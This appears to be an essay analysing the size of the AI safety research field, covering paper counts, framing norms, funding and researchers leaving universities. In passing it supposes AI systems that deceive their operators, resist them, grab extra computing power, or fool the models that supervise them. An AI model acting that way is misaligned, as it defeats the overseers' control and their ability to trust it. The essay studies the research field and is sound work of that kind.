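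Soares's examples fit Kuran's theory, but other explanations are possible. People sometimes tell him the elected officials are probably just saying what their supporters want to hear. He also collected much of his evidence from people who had agreed to comment on his book, while most of the people in AI he approached declined.

A safety researcher may therefore exaggerate her worry among friends and understate it in front of officials. The reactions to Soares's essay show that some disagreement is possible among friends. He wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small. One reader replied by naming a well-known sceptic who had put the chance of disaster at about 1%, and another had met informed people who put it at that level or lower. But both were reporting other people's doubts, which is easier than announcing their own. A list experiment inside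 safety organisations, with "I doubt that AI could cause human extinction" as the extra statement, would better show how many people there keep such doubts to themselves.

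## Have incentives and norms reduced the amount of safety research?

Dan Hendrycks reviewed the 2021 NeurIPS papers by hand and judged that about 2% related to safety. He and Thomas Woodside thought the right share for the field was above 30%. Later counts are higher, but they depend heavily on what people count as safety research.

### Counting safety papers

Hendrycks's 2% comes to about 47 of the 2,334 papers in the main NeurIPS track. He used the term "safety" broadly and listed no criteria. A narrower count for the same year excludes general work on reliability and includes 31 safety papers among the 4,674 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, or 0.7%.

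The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, tracks research published far beyond conferences. According to its *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 English-language safety articles between 2018 and 2023. These made up about 2% of all AI research, although yearly output roughly quadrupled over the period. ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal harmful side effects in the real world. This covers robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and bias, so a paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in fog could count. Papers that present benchmark gains as their main evidence are less likely to count, so ETO may miss some safety work written up to please reviewers.

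Semafor reports that some people in AI safety criticised the widening of the term beyond existential risk, while others welcomed it.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It counted as safety research work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, but not work on general reliability. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). On a similar definition, the share at ICLR and ICML in 2026 was 8.3%.

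The exact share is uncertain, because when Silva had a second model classify a sample of the papers, the two models often disagreed about whether safety was a main aim (kappa = 0.46). But such errors could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

Silva's figures for the whole period also show how much depends on the definition:

| What counts | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
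| Safety and ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk | 28 | 0.04% |

Interpretability makes such a difference because Silva counts any study that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it uses a toy model. The last row covers the subjects closest to the public arguments for worrying about catastrophe. Control research, for example, tries to stop a system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. The count in this row is probably too low, because each paper could have only one main subject, and a paper that attacks a model to extract advice on weapons might fall under another heading. The similar count that runs into 2026 put 101 papers under these four subjects, still only about 4% of its safety papers.

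A broader definition of safety research doesn't always give a higher estimate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, included robustness and explainability but found that only 6,442 of 102,329 papers (6.3%) were about safety or ethics. Their initial keyword search could miss papers that use other terms, and their data did not include NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, when safety research was growing fast.

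The share of safety research also depends on which papers are counted in the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI papers from companies such as Anthropic and universities such as Stanford. Between January 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability, including testing, accounted for 14% of the university papers and 20% of the company papers. These shares are high partly because the total excludes the rest of machine learning.

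Conferences have also grown so much that the number of papers on a subject can rise quickly without its share of all papers increasing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A subject with a constant 2% share would have gone from 24 papers a year to 241.

### Safety without extinction

Norms can change what researchers write without stopping them from writing. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, published in 2021 by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, listed research problems for an academic audience but left out a full discussion of existential risk. The following year, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that much of this audience "would not have been receptive" to such a discussion. They then described how many of the same problems were connected to human extinction.

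For some problems, the omission did little harm. For example, a small, deliberate change to an input can make a model give a badly wrong answer. A company sees this as a security flaw, while someone worried about extinction may fear that a powerful system will find inputs that fool the model supervising it. Both want models that are harder to fool, so a student can run the same experiment for either reason. Hendrycks and Woodside also expected it to be easy to interest machine learning researchers in "faithful outputs", which is close to honesty in AI systems.

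Other problems are much harder to present this way. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted research on "power-averseness", meaning a system's tendency to avoid gaining more power than it needs for a task. In 2022 they knew of only a handful of people working on it. A system that takes control of extra computers to finish its work might be reliable, so an author who can talk only about reliability would struggle to explain what is wrong with it. Customers may not ask for the research either. Hendrycks and Woodside raised the objection that no military would want a system that limited its own power.

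Presenting safety as reliability also affects how people measure success. Halving a classifier's errors on blurred photographs makes it more reliable, but doesn't show whether a more advanced system would deceive its operators. Since more capable models usually make fewer errors, people can mistake general progress for progress on safety, a problem Ren and colleagues named safetywashing.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* may also have discouraged worried students from speaking up. It discusses safety at length without making the case about extinction, so a student could easily have concluded that its four authors, all established researchers, weren't worried about extinction, and kept quiet herself. This is a guess about readers, and Hendrycks's explanation is evidence only of the resistance he expected. He and his coauthors never tested how reviewers would have treated a franker version.

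Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defend the broad framing as an accurate description of the field. They reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers discussed existential risk. They compare this work to safety engineering in aviation and medicine. They argue that tying AI safety to extinction can exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

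The reviewers searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers about robustness. They kept only papers whose authors gave a need for safe AI as a motivation, which makes the result more meaningful. But they acknowledge leaving out online forums and much company research, where many people who worry about extinction publish. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers can care about safety without caring about extinction, but poor evidence of how common each concern is.

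A broad definition probably brings more people into the field, but a funder who hears that safety research has quadrupled can't tell whether anyone is studying how to control a system that resists its operators. Reporting each subject separately, as Silva does, avoids much of this confusion.

Silva's own complaint is that safety researchers neglect racial harms. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Several studies found that methods meant to remove toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, but presented these failures as questions of ethics. Part of this division follows from Silva's definition, which puts most work on social bias in the ethics category. But the definition doesn't explain the researchers' own choice of words, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language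 of safety.

### The move out of universities

Counts of conference papers leave out some safety research because the people doing it left the institutions that reward such papers. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind attracted researchers in the early 2010s by offering more resources and time than universities could. Other researchers went to non-profits such as Redwood Research, which try to combine a company's speed with a university's freedom.

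American federal agencies showed little interest in alignment research, so the non-profits turned to donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent $205 million since January 2024. That equals about 410 typical computer science grants from the US National Science Foundation, using the rough figure of $500,000 per grant that Hendrycks and Woodside gave in 2022. Some of the money goes to universities.

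Donors also pay for training programmes such as MATS, a mentoring programme that is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. People outside universities clearly still publish at conferences when it suits them. MATS led 48 of the safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026, compared with 42 for Google DeepMind, though this count credits training programmes generously. Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51 if every paper with at least one author from the company is counted.

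The move mainly concerns research on the most advanced systems. Using a broad definition of safety research, ETO credits Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, Tsinghua University with 588, and Microsoft with 326. Company and university output is hard to compare because companies publish so much of their research on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* classifies companies' publications by title, but warns that an entry in DeepMind's index of papers isn't equivalent to a post on the front page of OpenAI's or Anthropic's website.

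Researchers who leave peer review lose feedback from reviewers they did not choose. A forum post may get detailed comments within a day, but only from people who already read the forum. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. This saves time, but someone he knows is more likely to share his assumptions.

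The researchers who warned in Transformer of groupthink about "scheming" AI systems also compare research on scheming to studies of ape language from about 50 years ago. They use the comparison to warn that researchers who expect a certain behaviour may read too much into what they see. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result might ask for a simpler explanation.

Reviewers with no ties to AI companies can be hard to find within such a small community. METR is a non-profit that tests leading companies' models, and its founder and several of its researchers came from such companies. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and now heads safety at a US government AI centre. These people know the systems well, and Transformer's sources said they generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith.

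Peer review alone doesn't bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations in their data stayed within one field, even though both groups publish at the same major conferences. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

### What else could have kept the field small?

If safety had made up the same share of papers in 2020 as in 2025, Silva's conferences would have published about 440 safety papers in 2020 instead of 34. Norms and incentives can explain at most part of this gap of roughly 400 papers, because many of the 2025 safety papers study language models that nobody had built in 2020.

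The possible causes make different predictions about when the field should have grown and who should have joined:

| Obstacle | When research should grow | Who should enter |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of ridicule | After respected researchers speak out | People who were already worried |
| Rewards for benchmark scores | When safety problems get accepted metrics | Anyone looking for a publishable result |
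| Few tractable problems | When new models make the problems testable | People who already study those models |
| Computing power and access | When capable models become cheap or open | University groups |
| Low pay and little funding | When donors and companies spend more | People whom they pay |
| Doubt about the risk | When doubters change their minds | Former sceptics |

Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. In the preceding year and a half, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, Hinton and Bengio had issued their warnings, and Meta had released its first Llama models, which university researchers could download and study. Nearly every explanation in the table predicts growth at about that point, so the timing does little to distinguish between them.

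Most of the growth in safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS seems to have come from ordinary machine learning researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The true share is higher, because the search covered only authors' affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements. Over the whole period, 120 papers, about 5%, acknowledge Open Philanthropy, so its grants can't directly account for most of the increase. The grants may have had a larger indirect effect, by funding the training of people who later found other support.

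The topics these researchers chose are evidence against ridicule being the main obstacle. If they had mostly been afraid to mention extinction, the change in 2023 should have led to many papers on the dangers most closely tied to extinction. Instead, 72% of Silva's safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training (teaching models to behave as people want) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). About 94% use automated metrics, and 37% of the abstracts describe no harm.

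This pattern looks more like the result of researchers finding new problems they could test. The reward for measurable results, which critics blame for neglect of other work, may have increased the number of safety papers once safety had suitable metrics. It may also have directed researchers towards the parts of safety that are easiest to score. However, a weaker version of the old norm could produce the same pattern if researchers still expect reviewers to dislike papers about losing control of AI. Some work on loss of control also appears outside conferences.

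Doubt about the risk can't have completely prevented safety research, because the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys had not become more afraid by the time the field took off. The typical researcher did expect advanced AI sooner, which may have made safety research seem less premature. Researchers could also study how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice without believing that AI might end humanity.

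Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for the total amount of safety research. According to the introduction to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold in three years. Companies now produce over 90% of these models, and the most capable ones are also the least transparent. If lack of computing power had been the main obstacle, safety research should have slowed down during these years, but this is when it grew fastest.

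Limited computing power and access affect which questions researchers ask. A university group can study the internals of an open model, or attack a closed one through its public interface. It usually can't find out how a company's training process made a model deceptive, because it has neither the data nor the computing power to repeat the training.

Researchers have a good financial reason to leave universities. According to Transformer, the average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But people who improve models also leave for higher pay, so these departures lower safety's share of research only if safety researchers are more likely than other researchers to leave, or to change subject when they leave. The higher share of safety work in companies' generative AI papers suggests that some safety researchers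 who leave continue working on safety. It may also mean that companies publish safety research more freely than discoveries that would help their competitors.

Most of the stories about ridicule come from researchers in North America and Britain. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of AI safety articles published per year, by ETO's broad definition, grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. General growth in Chinese and Indian AI research probably explains much of the difference, and most of these articles have little to do with human extinction. But less ridicule from well-known Western researchers can't explain growth across the whole field.

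Norms could still have had a lasting effect by keeping people out early. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that if more people had worked on safety in 2009, many more professors would have been able to supervise students in 2022. If ten extra professors had started in 2010 and each had trained one new researcher every two years, they would have trained 60 by 2022, not counting those researchers' own students. Old norms may explain some of today's shortage of supervisors even if few researchers now fear ridicule.

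### Impact statements and public grants

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to change researchers' behaviour directly by requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Authors could say if they thought the question did not apply to their work. The study of highly cited papers by Birhane and colleagues found that very few had discussed harms before then. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with questions in a checklist.

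The requirement doesn't seem to have produced much new safety research. Safety research made up 0.7% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, and 1.0% in 2022. The three conferences have had similar shares, although only NeurIPS introduced the requirement in 2020. This comparison is weak, because many of the same people submit to all three. But the result isn't surprising, since an author can quickly write a paragraph about harms and continue the same research. The statements may have made some authors think harder about consequences, but that would not show up in a count of safety papers.

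Public grants give researchers a stronger reason to change subject. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that a doctoral student costs an American university about $100,000 a year. Students at top universities typically lead one paper at a major conference every three years. If all the money went to such students, it would pay for 200 years of work and about 67 papers. That would be useful, but it is a small number compared with the 1,282 safety papers that Silva counted in 2025 alone.

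Some of those 67 papers might have been written without the grants, because some of the students would have worked on safety anyway. A good test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group were still working on safety five years later. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Governments can also hire safety researchers themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute announced ten of its papers in *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), on subjects from safeguards against misuse to loss of control. If safety's share at NeurIPS was close to Silva's average of 6.4%, the conference had about 340 safety papers, so ten would be at most 3% of them. The institute could make a bigger difference on loss of control, where the conferences have published so little that even a few papers a year would be a large addition.
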